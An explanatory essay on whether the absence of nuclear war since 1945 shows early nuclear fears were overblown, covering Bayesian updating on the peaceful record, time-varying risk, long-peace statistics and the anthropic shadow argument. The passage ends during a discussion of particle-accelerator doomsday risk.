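# Is humanity's survival evidence that early nuclear fears were overblown?

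## What were the early nuclear fears, and why is survival disputed as evidence against them?

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, the political scientist Joseph Nye (2023) put the number of warheads at about fifty thousand at the Cold War peak and about thirteen thousand more recently, held by nine states.

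In the 1940s, 1950s and early 1960s, many well-informed people, including physicists, philosophers, diplomats and military strategists, warned that a nuclear war was coming, that it could wipe out humanity, or both. No such war followed. Many people have since concluded that the early fears were overblown, and some now cite them in response to warnings about AI. Others reply that the absence of nuclear war proves very little, because if one had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it.

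Part of the trouble in judging between them is that "the early alarm" was never a single claim.

### Three claims inside the alarm

People who talk about nuclear alarm usually run together:

1. The likelihood claim: a nuclear war, or at least some nuclear explosion, would probably happen within a given period.
2. The severity claim: such a war would end civilisation, or kill everyone.
3. The urgency claim: the danger justified drastic action, and soon.

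A person can hold one of these views without the others. A general might expect nuclear war within a few years and think that his country could survive it. Someone else might put the chance of war at one in a hundred and still want governments to set everything else aside to prevent it, because of what is at stake. The American writer Jonathan Schell argued in roughly that way in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). A reviewer in The New York Review of Books quotes him as holding that people must treat nuclear weapons "as though we knew for a certainty" that their use would end the species. Schell wasn't certain that it would, and his case for urgency didn't depend on certainty.

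The peaceful record is evidence about how likely nuclear war was, but hardly evidence about how bad one would have been, since nobody has ever fought a war with hydrogen bombs. An older prediction of catastrophe, by contrast, has been tested. In *Atomic Obsession*, a book-length attack on nuclear alarm, the political scientist John Mueller (2010) recalls that the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin was one of many people between the world wars who declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. European civilisation survived that war, so Baldwin's prediction was wrong.

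Mueller does think that people inflated the severity claim, but he bases this on the physical effects of the bombs, not on the absence of war. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, said in 1946 that three or four men with smuggled atomic bombs could "blow up New York". Mueller estimates that a Hiroshima-sized bomb set off at ground level would blow up about one percent of the city's area. This is a good objection to Oppenheimer's claim, but it doesn't address the fear of an all-out war with thousands of much larger weapons. Mueller also grants that some nuclear attacks could do enough damage to a society to be called "existential".

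The urgency of acting depends on both the likelihood and the severity of nuclear war, whether the proposed action would have helped, and what its drawbacks would have been. A record of peace can weaken the case for urgency only by weakening the claim that war was likely.

### What the forecasters said

The critics' favourite example is a prediction by C. P. Snow, a British novelist and scientist. In a 1960 address on the moral duties of scientists, quoted by Mueller, he said, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." Snow called this a certainty and added that he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

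Snow predicted that bombs would go off, and a single accident at an airbase would have fulfilled that prediction. Later writers have made it stronger. Nye, for example, writes that Snow declared nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty". Snow also said the outcome was certain unless governments restricted nuclear arms, a condition that quotations tend to omit. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) printed excerpts of his reasoning in its newsletter in January 1961. Snow thought that a dozen or more states could equip themselves with bombs in perhaps six years. He claimed to know, "with the certainty of statistical truth", that if enough states made enough of these weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness.

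The condition Snow attached to his prediction does not really excuse its failure. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign arms control agreements after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but Mueller points out that these did not reduce either side's nuclear capacity, and both arsenals kept growing. Snow has a better excuse in how few states acquired the bomb. He expected many to have it, but the spread stalled. Nye counted eight states with a nuclear device in 1986, and there are nine now. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union alone built far more weapons than existed when Snow spoke, and none of them went off in the way he meant. Nye also faults Snow's statistics. Snow treated nuclear risk like a series of independent coin flips, where enough flips make heads nearly certain, but a frightening year can make leaders more careful in the next one.

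The philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other signatories issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which the scientists' organisation Pugwash publishes, in July of that year. By then, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists essay for the manifesto's seventieth anniversary, three countries had nuclear weapons, and the two superpowers had recently shown that hydrogen bombs worked. The signatories feared fallout more than the blast. They wrote that the loss of everybody in London, New York and Moscow would be one of the "minor disasters" of such a war, and that the world might recover from it in a few centuries. But a bomb could now be 2,500 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. If it exploded near the ground or under water, it would throw radioactive particles into the upper air, and these would sink back slowly as dust or rain over a very wide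 area. Such dust had already fallen on Japanese fishermen after the American test at Bikini. The signatories therefore warned that fighting with these weapons "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

The Russell-Einstein Manifesto warned that a war with H-bombs "might quite possibly" end the human race, and the signatories intended the hedge. They admitted that no one knew how far the radioactive particles might spread, and that none of the experts they had in mind would call the worst results certain. They said much less about the likelihood of war than people remember. They held that nuclear weapons "will certainly be employed" in any future world war, but gave no odds or date for the war itself. They put the most emphasis on urgency. They wanted governments to give up war altogether, because they expected any ban on H-bombs to collapse as soon as fighting broke out.

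Very little in the manifesto is a prediction that seventy years without nuclear war could refute. The exception is the choice the signatories put to their readers between ending the human race and renouncing war, because humanity has so far done neither.

Russell had gone further on his own in 1951. Mueller quotes him in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018), an essay on the Cato Institute's site. Russell wrote that by the end of the century, one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single world government with a monopoly of the major weapons. None of them had happened by 2000. Russell did add "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", and a defender could say that something unforeseeable did occur, but then no outcome could have proved the prediction wrong.

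Other forecasters of the period differed just as much in what they claimed. Joseph Grew, an American diplomat, concluded in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". He was wrong, but he was predicting war, not nuclear war in particular. The strategist Herman Kahn warned around 1960 that the world would not reach the year 2000, and perhaps not even 1965, without a cataclysm unless people gave the strategic problem more serious thought. It is unclear whether they then gave it enough thought.

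### "It did not happen, so they were wrong"

Mueller puts the case against all these people in one sentence: "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." He has other arguments, among them that Soviet leaders never wanted a war with the West. But the argument about luck is the one that requires no knowledge of Soviet archives, and it is the one most people have in mind when they conclude that those who feared nuclear war were wrong because it did not happen.

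One thing the inference skips over is the difference between a fear that didn't come true and a fear that was unreasonable. A man who drives home drunk and arrives safely has still taken a stupid risk, and his wife was right to worry. To judge her worry, one asks what she knew when he set off. In the same way, a judgement on the people of 1955 has to start from what they could know in 1955, when hydrogen bombs were new and nobody could say how far the fallout would travel. Mueller himself calls the early fears understandable, "especially at first". He also allows that a healthy appreciation of the danger led to better safety practices, which means that some of the fear may have helped to keep the peace. (That defence has its limits. If a warning counts as vindicated when the disaster comes and also when it doesn't, nobody can ever test it.)

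How much a non-event should count against a fear also depends on how confident the fearful person was. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war in the 1962 crisis at between one in three and one in two, though Nye, who reports the figure, adds that this need not have meant unlimited nuclear war. Peace is only weak evidence against an estimate of one in three, because that estimate already made peace the more likely outcome. Snow's forecast was proved wrong after ten years without an explosion, because he had called it a "certainty".

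Probability theory has a way of making "a small knock" exact. Suppose a postman takes over a new round and hears that the dog at number 12 is dangerous. He isn't sure whether to believe it, so he gives it even odds. That is his *prior*, the probability he assigns before the evidence comes in. Suppose also that a dangerous dog would go for him on one day in five, and a harmless dog never would. On his first day nothing happens. A quiet day was certain if the dog is harmless and 80 percent likely if it is dangerous. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.25, the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other. The rule for using it is short:

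odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Even odds times 1.25 come to 1.25 to 1, so the postman's *posterior*, his probability after the evidence, is about 56 percent that the dog is harmless. One quiet day is weak evidence. If each day is independent of the others, ten quiet days in a row have a likelihood ratio of about 9.3 and raise his probability to about 90 percent. A colleague who began 90 percent sure that the dog was dangerous would be at about 50 percent after the same ten days. The two postmen gave the same evidence the same weight, but they still disagree because they started with different probabilities.

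In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) states the general principle that new evidence shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made it likely, in proportion to how likely they made it. So evidence that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true should not change anyone's confidence in it. For example, if dangerous dogs are brown exactly as often as harmless ones, the likelihood ratio is one, and a postman learns nothing about his safety from seeing that a dog is brown.

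### "Nobody would be here to say so"

Defenders of the early alarm argue that humanity's survival is not evidence that the Cold War was safe. Anyone who looks back on the Cold War will find that humanity survived it, however dangerous it was, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be left to look. On this view, the observation was guaranteed whether the Cold War was safe or very dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is one and it favours neither possibility.

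In *Anthropics made easy?* (2018), Stuart Armstrong reports asking seven people at or around a conference of effective altruists whether surviving the Cold War was evidence that it had been less dangerous. He thinks it was, though he had only recently come to that view, and he counted five of the seven answers as wrong. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the opposing reasoning to natural disasters in a short 2005 paper, which Thomas quotes in order to dispute it. On their account, anyone who looks back is bound to see a run of good luck, "no matter how frequent the sterilization events".

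The reply gets much of its appeal from a familiar and real mistake, *survivorship bias*, which is treating cases that survived a filter as typical of all the cases that entered it. Thomas gives the example of David, who wants to know whether a Mediterranean diet is good for the heart. He finds ten people who follow the diet and have reached the age of 100, and none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is worthless as evidence for the diet, because David looked only for centenarians, and he could presumably have found ten of them even if the diet were rather unhealthy.

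But Thomas then supposes that David had picked his ten people at random when they were young, and that all ten had lived to 100. That would be good evidence for the diet, even though the people are just as old and their hearts just as sound as before. Only the way David chose them has changed. So anyone who objects that a sample contains only survivors also has to ask whether their survival was itself surprising.

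An *observation selection effect* is a distortion that arises because some outcomes leave nobody able to observe them. The usual illustration comes from Bostrom. In Thomas's retelling, a woman called Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes, and every fish she catches is longer than six inches. If she knows about the holes, her catch is no evidence that the pond has no small fish, because small fish would swim through the net and her catch would look the same even if the pond were full of them. Her likelihood ratio is one. If she didn't know how big the holes were, catching only large fish would be some evidence that there were no small ones.

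No one can observe a history in which nuclear war killed everyone, so humanity's survival is disputed as evidence that the risk was low. Some thinkers argue more generally that this selection effect, which they call the *anthropic shadow*, leads people to underestimate the risk of catastrophe. Critics, including Thomas, reply that if the risks were high, humanity needed luck to survive at all, so its survival is some evidence that they were lower.

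Whoever is right about that, the reply applies only to a war that would have killed everyone, or very nearly everyone. It therefore depends on the strongest form of the severity claim, which the signatories of 1955 would only call quite possible. It does not help a forecaster like Snow, because if one of the bombs he warned about had gone off by accident in 1966, more than three billion people would still have been alive to learn of it.

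## How much does a record without nuclear war count against those fears?

If we assume for now that somebody would have been around to record a nuclear war, we can treat the years without one as the postman treated his quiet days. Each year is a small piece of evidence that the danger was low. A sensible starting point is 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, because only one country had nuclear weapons before then. From 1949 to 2026 is 77 years.

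### Seventy-seven years without a war

The *annual risk* is the chance that a nuclear war begins in a given year. Assume that it stays the same from year to year. If it is 1 percent, the chance of getting through one year is 0.99, the chance of getting through two is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of getting through all 77 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 77 times, which is about 46 percent. The same sum for other risks gives:

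| Annual risk | Chance of 77 years without nuclear war | Likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 1 |
| 1% | 46% | 2 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 48 |
| 10% | 0.03% | about 3,100 |

Anyone who believed in a constant risk of 10 percent a year was almost certainly wrong, and 5 percent is also hard to reconcile with the record. But a risk of 1 percent a year is consistent with it, since the chance of avoiding nuclear war for this long would have been roughly even. Someone who starts with even odds between 0.1 percent and 1 percent should end at two to one for the lower figure, which is a small change. Even if nuclear war had been impossible, the record would be only 2.2 times as likely as it is under the 1 percent estimate.

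Robert Steward, an officer in the Illinois Air National Guard, concluded in a 2017 paper, *Assessing The Uncertainty Of Nuclear Deterrence*, that no existing data or argument can distinguish a rate of one nuclear war every 100 years from a rate of one every 10,000 years. This is a slight overstatement, because 77 years without nuclear war are about twice as likely at the lower rate. But that is still weak evidence for choosing between rates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

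The engineer Martin Hellman points out that if the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, a child born today, with a life expectancy of about 85 years, would more likely than not live to see one. So the record is very weak evidence against an estimate that would justify a great deal of alarm.

Recent forecasts are mostly lower. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) surveyed 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. According to the Belfer Center, the median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least ten million people by 2045 at 5 percent, or about 0.24 percent a year. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters at the prediction platform Metaculus gave a 0.35 percent chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 and thought this similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. If the annual risk were constant at 0.24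 or 0.35 percent, the chance of 77 years without such an event would be 83 or 76 percent, respectively. Most of today's disagreement is about risks of this size, and the record is too short to settle it.

### Narrow and broad priors

Nobody in 1949 or 1962 knew the annual risk of nuclear war, so a realistic prior spreads probability across many possible risks. How much the record should change someone's estimate depends on how wide that spread is. The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, explains why with a hypothetical person who has just lived through the Cuban missile crisis. This person thinks the crisis had a 25 percent chance of ending in nuclear war and that each year has a 4 percent chance of a crisis as bad. Multiplying the two gives an annual risk of 1 percent. Then 62 years pass without a nuclear war.

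If the person was unsure to begin with, and thought the true risk might be anything from zero to 5 percent with an average of 1 percent, the best guess should fall to about 0.64 percent. If the person was confident that the risk was very close to 1 percent, the best guess should fall only to 0.986 percent. The same years of peace lower the unsure person's estimate more because that person gave some credence to risks of 3 or 4 percent, which the peace makes much less plausible. The confident person had already given such risks almost no weight, so the estimate barely changes.

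Dynomight compares the record without nuclear war to a dinner party where each guest has a revolver. If each revolver is either full or empty, a guest who fires at himself and survives learns that his is empty. If he already knows that every revolver has bullets in exactly half its chambers, he learns nothing about the gun by surviving.

Dynomight thinks that any reasonable prior on nuclear war should be broad, because the politics involved are far too complicated for anyone to be sure that the risk is almost exactly 1 percent. This seems right. A motor insurer can be confident about its accident rate because it has data on millions of drivers, but there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. Skilled forecasters also disagree widely about the risk. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), reports that in March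 2022 eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, so a narrow prior would need a justification.

A simple broad prior is the exponential distribution, which gives most weight to risks near zero and steadily less to higher ones. Its weight at risk r is proportional to e^(−r/m), where m is the average. The chance of T peaceful years at risk r is close to e^(−rT). Multiplying them gives another exponential distribution, with a smaller average:

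new average = m ÷ (1 + mT)

Over 77 years, an average of 1 percent falls to about 0.56 percent, and an average of 10 percent falls to about 1.1 percent. The two people's estimates, which began ten times apart, are now about two times apart. Because mT is in the denominator, nobody with a prior of this shape can finish above 1 ÷ 77, or 1.3 percent, however worried they were in 1949.

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* objects that Bayesian methods help people adjust their own guesses but offer no way to decide between one person's guess and another's. This is too pessimistic about high guesses, which converge as years pass without nuclear war, but it is correct about low ones. A guess averaging 0.1 percent a year falls only to 0.093 percent after 77 years of peace, so two people who start at 0.1 percent and 0.01 percent will still be about ten times apart.

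People worried about nuclear war also shouldn't find the formula very reassuring. An average risk of 1.1 percent a year, with the uncertainty that remains around it, still implies about a 47 percent chance of nuclear war in the next 77 years.

(Some people might have been unable to believe in 1949 that the risk was under 5 percent. Their estimate would stay above 5 percent today, since no evidence can raise a possibility that they had ruled out. But on their own view this much peace had less than a 2 percent chance of happening, and at some point that is a reason to doubt the view.)

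### What this means for the early claims

The record counts most heavily against forecasters who called nuclear war within a decade certain. If "certain" means 99 percent, they gave ten years without nuclear war a 1 percent chance, while a forecaster who put the risk at 1 percent a year gave it about 90 percent. Ten such years therefore favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of about 90. A listener who gave the two equal credence at the start should have given the confident one about 1 percent ten years later.

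Predictions over longer periods can sound almost as grim but fit the record much better. Suppose someone had said in 1949 that nuclear war was as likely as not within fifty years. That implies an annual risk of only 1.4 percent, though many people would have called the prediction alarmist. At that rate, the chance of seventy-seven years without nuclear war was 34 percent. An annual risk of 0.1 percent makes that record 2.7 times as likely, which isn't enough to refute the prediction.

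Claims about how deadly a nuclear war would be remain untested, however long the world goes without one. If anything, deterrence means the record slightly supports the pessimists. Leaders who expect a war to be worse have more reason to avoid it, so peace is weak evidence that leaders expected something terrible.

Past wars are also a poor guide to how severe a nuclear war would be. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk theorist Nassim Taleb studied 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years. A few enormous wars account for much of the total death toll, so a sample can easily miss the largest possible wars. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average toll of large wars is at least one and a half times the average in the historical record.

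### Risk that changed over time

All of these calculations assume that 1955 was as dangerous as 1995. Few people believe that, and the assumption matters a great deal here because those who were frightened in 1955 feared the years just ahead of them.

Suppose instead that the annual risk was 5 percent for the first fifteen years, until 1964, and 0.2 percent in the 62 years since. The chance of no nuclear war over the whole period is then 41 percent, close to the 46 percent for a constant annual risk of 1 percent, so we cannot tell from the record which is right. But if the early risk was 5 percent a year, the chance of a nuclear war by 1964 was 54 percent, and the people who expected one were being sensible.

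The evidence against high early risks therefore has to come mostly from the early years, and there aren't many of them. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war favour an annual risk of 1 percent over one of 10 percent by about 1,500 to one, but the first fifteen years alone favour it by only about four to one. A critic who uses the calm of the 1990s against the fears of the 1950s needs a reason to think the danger was the same in both decades.

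The risk may not have fallen steadily, though. The economist Carl Lundgren, in *What Are the Odds?* (2013), thought that accidental war became more likely late in the Cold War. He dates the superpowers' move towards "launch on warning" from about 1976. This means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land, which leaves leaders fifteen minutes or less to spot a false alarm. In his model, the risk of accidental nuclear war over 44 years of Cold War is 18 percent without launch on warning and 71 percent with it in place throughout.

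Lundgren rightly counted the absence of nuclear war as evidence and still estimated the total risk over the Cold War at 61 percent, or about 2.1 percent a year. Many of his inputs are guesses. When he halved or doubled ten of them to lower the risk, the total fell to 16 percent, and when he did the opposite, it rose to 95 percent. The 61 percent is therefore unreliable as a measurement, but it shows that someone can fully account for the absence of nuclear war and still conclude that nuclear war had been more likely than not.

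The danger is also concentrated in a few crises. Kwong and colleagues count only "a handful of crises" since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible, and Steward counts three: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If nearly all the risk falls in such crises, the record amounts to three trials by Steward's count. Even if each crisis had a one in ten chance of becoming a nuclear war, there would be a 73 percent chance that none of the three did.

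Dynomight's 1 percent annual chance of nuclear war came from multiplying a 4 percent annual chance of a crisis as bad as the Cuban missile crisis by a 25 percent chance that such a crisis leads to war. If no crisis that bad has happened since 1962 (some people would dispute this), that is decent evidence that the 4 percent was too high, because at that rate there was only an 8 percent chance of going 62 years without one. But it is no evidence about the 25 percent, so a person could reasonably worry less about ordinary years and still fear the next crisis just as much.

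Conventional conflicts also cluster in time. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examined the gaps between conflicts for pairs of states from the early nineteenth century to 2014. The gaps followed a power law, meaning that many were short and a few were extremely long. Very long gaps would be rarer if each pair had a constant risk of conflict. Two rivals can therefore go a long time without fighting even if their relationship hasn't permanently changed.

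### Alarm as a cause of safety

Fear may also have made the world safer by prompting people to act. Suppose the annual risk of nuclear war would have been 5 percent if nobody had worried, and that action prompted by worry cut it to 1 percent. The absence of nuclear war is then evidence about the 1 percent risk the world actually ran, so it cannot show that a warning of 5 percent "unless we do something" was wrong.

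There is decent evidence that fear changes what leaders do. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a 50 percent chance that Vladimir Putin would order tactical nuclear strikes if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. President Biden reportedly spoke of "Armageddon", and the fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later acknowledged that such concerns were part of why the United States was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons. Russia withdrew from the city that November before Ukraine had encircled its troops, so the estimate was never tested.

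This evidence is about officials with intelligence briefings in the middle of a crisis, so it doesn't show that novelists' speeches and scientists' manifestos had the same effect. Anyone who credits them with the peace needs to show which decisions they changed. The argument also creates a problem for defenders of the early alarm, because if alarm kept the risk low, then the risk was low, and a forecaster who predicted war whatever anyone did was still wrong.

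Fear can also make war more likely. Countries adopt launch on warning because they fear losing their missiles on the ground. Lundgren recounts that in 1983 Soviet leaders apparently thought Able Archer, a NATO command exercise, might be cover for a first strike. Judging whether fear lowered the risk overall requires historical evidence beyond a count of years without nuclear war.

### Is the long peace more than luck?

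Historians often call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because the great powers have not fought a major war against each other. A large war between them is one of the most likely routes to nuclear war. If statisticians could show that such wars had become rarer for some lasting reason, that would be separate evidence that the nuclear danger had fallen.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He called a war large if it ranked in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625 deaths. A large war began about every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939 but only about every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003, which looks like a dramatic improvement.

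The sizes of wars follow a power law, so long gaps between very large wars are common. Clauset asks us to imagine that people's heights followed one too, with the average unchanged. About 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of them would pass many tiny people before meeting a giant, and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

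Clauset simulated histories in which the chance of a war being large never changed. He kept the real starting dates of the wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. In 62 percent of these histories, there was a lull at least as long and as quiet as the one after 1940. He calculated that the present pattern would have to last about another hundred years to meet the usual standard for statistical significance. In the same model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once every 161 years.

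The 62 percent figure makes the no-change view look somewhat stronger than it is. It is the chance of such a lull at some point in 180 years, but people had a reason to look specifically at the years after 1945. If the 24 large wars in the data had occurred at random at a steady rate, the chance of five or fewer in the 64 years from 1940 would be about 15 percent, which is still not very unusual.

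Cirillo and Taleb reached a similar conclusion from their longer record. Wars that killed at least five million people were on average 93 years apart, with great variation, so sixty years without one proves little. At that rate, a gap of at least sixty years has about a 52 percent chance. They said that the data favour neither a change nor the absence of one. *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of forecasting research, goes further, stating that a few decades of relative peace "means nothing statistically". However, those decades are still weak evidence of an improvement, and a test that needs another century to detect an improvement cannot rule one out.

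Several later studies looked directly for a break in the data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used two methods and treated breaks found by both as the most reliable. In the main data set, it found one break just before the First World War and another just after the Second, but the results were less certain when deaths were adjusted for world population. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also found that the series was less stable than earlier work had suggested, and that a change most likely came in 1950. An earlier analysis by two of the same researchers had pointed to 1965, as PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War* reports. The change may well be real, but its estimated date depends on the method.

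If there was a break around 1950, it may have marked the end of an unusually violent period. Clauset's figures imply nine large wars between 1823 and 1913, or one every ten years. The rate since 1940 is only slightly lower. On this reading, the world after 1945 returned to something like the nineteenth-century pattern of recurring large wars. As recently as 2025, Clauset, Walter and colleagues described claims of a lasting trend towards fewer or smaller wars as controversial in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*.

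Even if war has become less likely, the cause is uncertain. Steward mentions national wealth and economic interdependence as well as the fear of nuclear war. Lundgren tried to estimate how much nuclear weapons contributed. Based on the period from 1855 to 1945, which included two world wars, he assumed that without nuclear deterrence a general war among the great powers would have a 2.5 percent chance of starting each year. At that rate, there was about a 19 percent chance of going 66 years without one even if nuclear weapons deterred nobody. He began with an open mind about the share of such wars that nuclear threats prevent, and the 66 years of peace raised his average estimate from 50 percent to 65 percent. His 95 percent range for the true share ran from 0.5 percent to 99.94 percent.

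## What is the anthropic shadow argument?

The calculations so far were based on the assumption that somebody would have been alive to record a nuclear war. The anthropic shadow argument drops that assumption, and its best-known version is an attempt to calculate how much survivors will underestimate the danger.

The name comes from *Anthropic Shadow*, a 2010 paper by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom about whether scientists underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars. It hardly discusses nuclear war. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade, and Sandberg and Bostrom worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival.

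### The supervolcano model

The model has one possible disaster in some period of the past, such as a supervolcano eruption. P is the chance that it happens, and Q is the chance that humanity survives if it does. With probability 1 − P, there is no eruption and people exist today. With probability PQ, there is an eruption and people survive it. Otherwise, there is an eruption and humanity dies out.

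Anyone who exists today must be in one of the first two situations, which have a combined probability of 1 − P + PQ. To find the probability that there was an eruption, given that we exist, divide the part with an eruption by the total:

P(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

In the paper's example, an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening (P = 0.5), and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1). Imagine a thousand Earths in this position. Five hundred never have the eruption. The other five hundred do, and people survive on fifty of them. That leaves 550 inhabited Earths, of which fifty, or about 9 percent, have an eruption in their past. A geologist who estimated the chance of an eruption from the inhabited Earths alone would put it at about 9 percent, when it was really 50 percent.

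Ćirković and his co-authors divide the true chance by the chance given that we exist, and call the result the overconfidence parameter:

P ÷ P(catastrophe | we exist) = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

In the example this is 0.55 ÷ 0.1, or 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues take it to mean that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate. Ćirković had already published the same model and figure in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where he called the figure "a gross error in the risk estimates".

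The parameter depends heavily on how deadly the disaster is. If P stays at 0.5, the formula gives:

| Chance that humanity survives the disaster (Q) | Chance of a past disaster, given that we exist | Overconfidence parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49.7% | 1.005 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | infinite |

The geologist example helps explain the last row. If nobody survives an eruption, she will find no eruptions on any inhabited Earth, whether the true chance was 1 percent or 99 percent. Her count is always zero, so she can't multiply it by anything to recover the true chance. In the formula, the numerator falls towards 1 − P while the denominator falls to zero, so the ratio grows without limit. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, the 2010 paper therefore recommends "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

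The parameter is also larger for rarer disasters. If Q stays at 0.1 and P falls from 50 percent to 1 percent, the parameter rises from 5.5 to 9.9. It can never exceed 1 ÷ Q, though, so a disaster that humanity would probably survive can't produce a large distortion, however rare it is.

This algebra is correct, but how it applies to our own estimates is less clear. The example starts from a known chance and works out what survivors would see, while a real geologist has to infer the chance from what she sees. This is Thomas's central criticism. He explains that the eruptions in a survivor's past tend to fall short of a known chance by a factor of 5.5, but that someone who has counted eruptions shouldn't raise an estimate by that factor.

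The 2010 paper also has a more general model, which gets much less attention. Suppose there are N occasions on which a disaster could happen. On each one it happens with probability α, and if it happens it is lethal with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and finds exactly k disasters in the past is

(N choose k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick which k occasions had the disasters. For nuclear war k is zero, and the whole expression reduces to (1 − α)^N. The lethality β has dropped out, so a clean record carries no information about how deadly the disaster would have been. The authors say so themselves.

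But the expression still depends on α. With 77 occasions and a 1 percent chance of disaster on each, it gives 46 percent, the same figure as in the table of annual risks above. A clean record that someone survives to read is more probable when disasters are rare, even if every disaster is fatal. This makes it hard to justify putting no confidence in the record. A defender of the argument would answer that we should take the reader's existence as given from the start, and most of the later dispute is about whether that is right.

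### The shadow and the craters

The model doesn't yet include when the disaster happens, which matters because humans took a long time to evolve. An object between 10 and 20 kilometres across hit the Earth about 65 million years ago, when the dinosaurs went extinct, and humans evolved afterwards. If an object that size had struck a million years ago, there might well be nobody here now. Ćirković wrote in 2007 that we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday, because it would have prevented our existence.

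The 2010 paper illustrates this with a diagram in which time runs from left to right, ending at the present, and severity increases upwards. A sloping line marks the worst disaster at each date that would still have allowed us to exist. The line falls towards the right because later disasters would have left life less time to recover. Disasters above the line are in the anthropic shadow, and the record can't contain any of them.

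"Anthropic Shadow" plots Earth's known impact craters by size and age. The corner of the plot for large, recent craters is empty, and the crater from 65 million years ago is the only clear outlier. The paper argues that the absence of a crater from an object 100 kilometres wide in the last million years doesn't show that such impacts are improbable, because nobody would be here to discover one.

The plot is a fair illustration of the anthropic shadow but poor evidence that the shadow has hidden anything. If an object like the one that hit 65 million years ago arrives once every 65 million years on average, the chance of one in the last million years is about 1.5 percent. That corner of the plot would almost certainly be empty even if nobody had needed to survive. A commenter on *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a forum post that introduced the paper to a wider audience, also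 thought the risk from planet-killing impacts has probably fallen over time. Ćirković and his co-authors admit that the ages of many craters are poorly known.

They also concede in a footnote that astronomers now learn more about the danger of impacts by searching for asteroids than by counting craters. An asteroid still in orbit hasn't hit Earth, so finding it doesn't depend on our having survived its impact.

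### A bound that survival could not bias

Five years before the anthropic shadow was named, two of the people behind these ideas had tried to get around the problem. They were worried about particle accelerators. Some people feared that collisions at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York might create a black hole, produce a form of strange matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same, or trigger "vacuum decay", in which empty space collapses into a lower energy state and destroys everything the collapse reaches.

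In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees offered reassurance about particle accelerators by pointing out that cosmic rays have bombarded the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with collisions far more energetic than any accelerator's, and both are still here. Tegmark and Bostrom replied in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), a longer version of the short paper quoted earlier, that arguments from the Earth's long survival give "a false sense of security" because of the selection effect. They thought that survival didn't seem to rule out even a universe in which the average neighbourhood is sterilised every 10,000 years.

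This is a very strong claim. At that rate, the chance of a given planet lasting four billion years would be one in a number more than 173,000 digits long. Anyone who accepts the reasoning has to say that the Earth's age is no evidence against a hypothesis that made its survival that improbable.

Tegmark and Bostrom still tried to estimate the rate, using evidence not biased by their own survival. None of the other planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and astronomers can see many stars more than ten billion years old. Most of the disasters they considered would have left visible damage beyond Earth.

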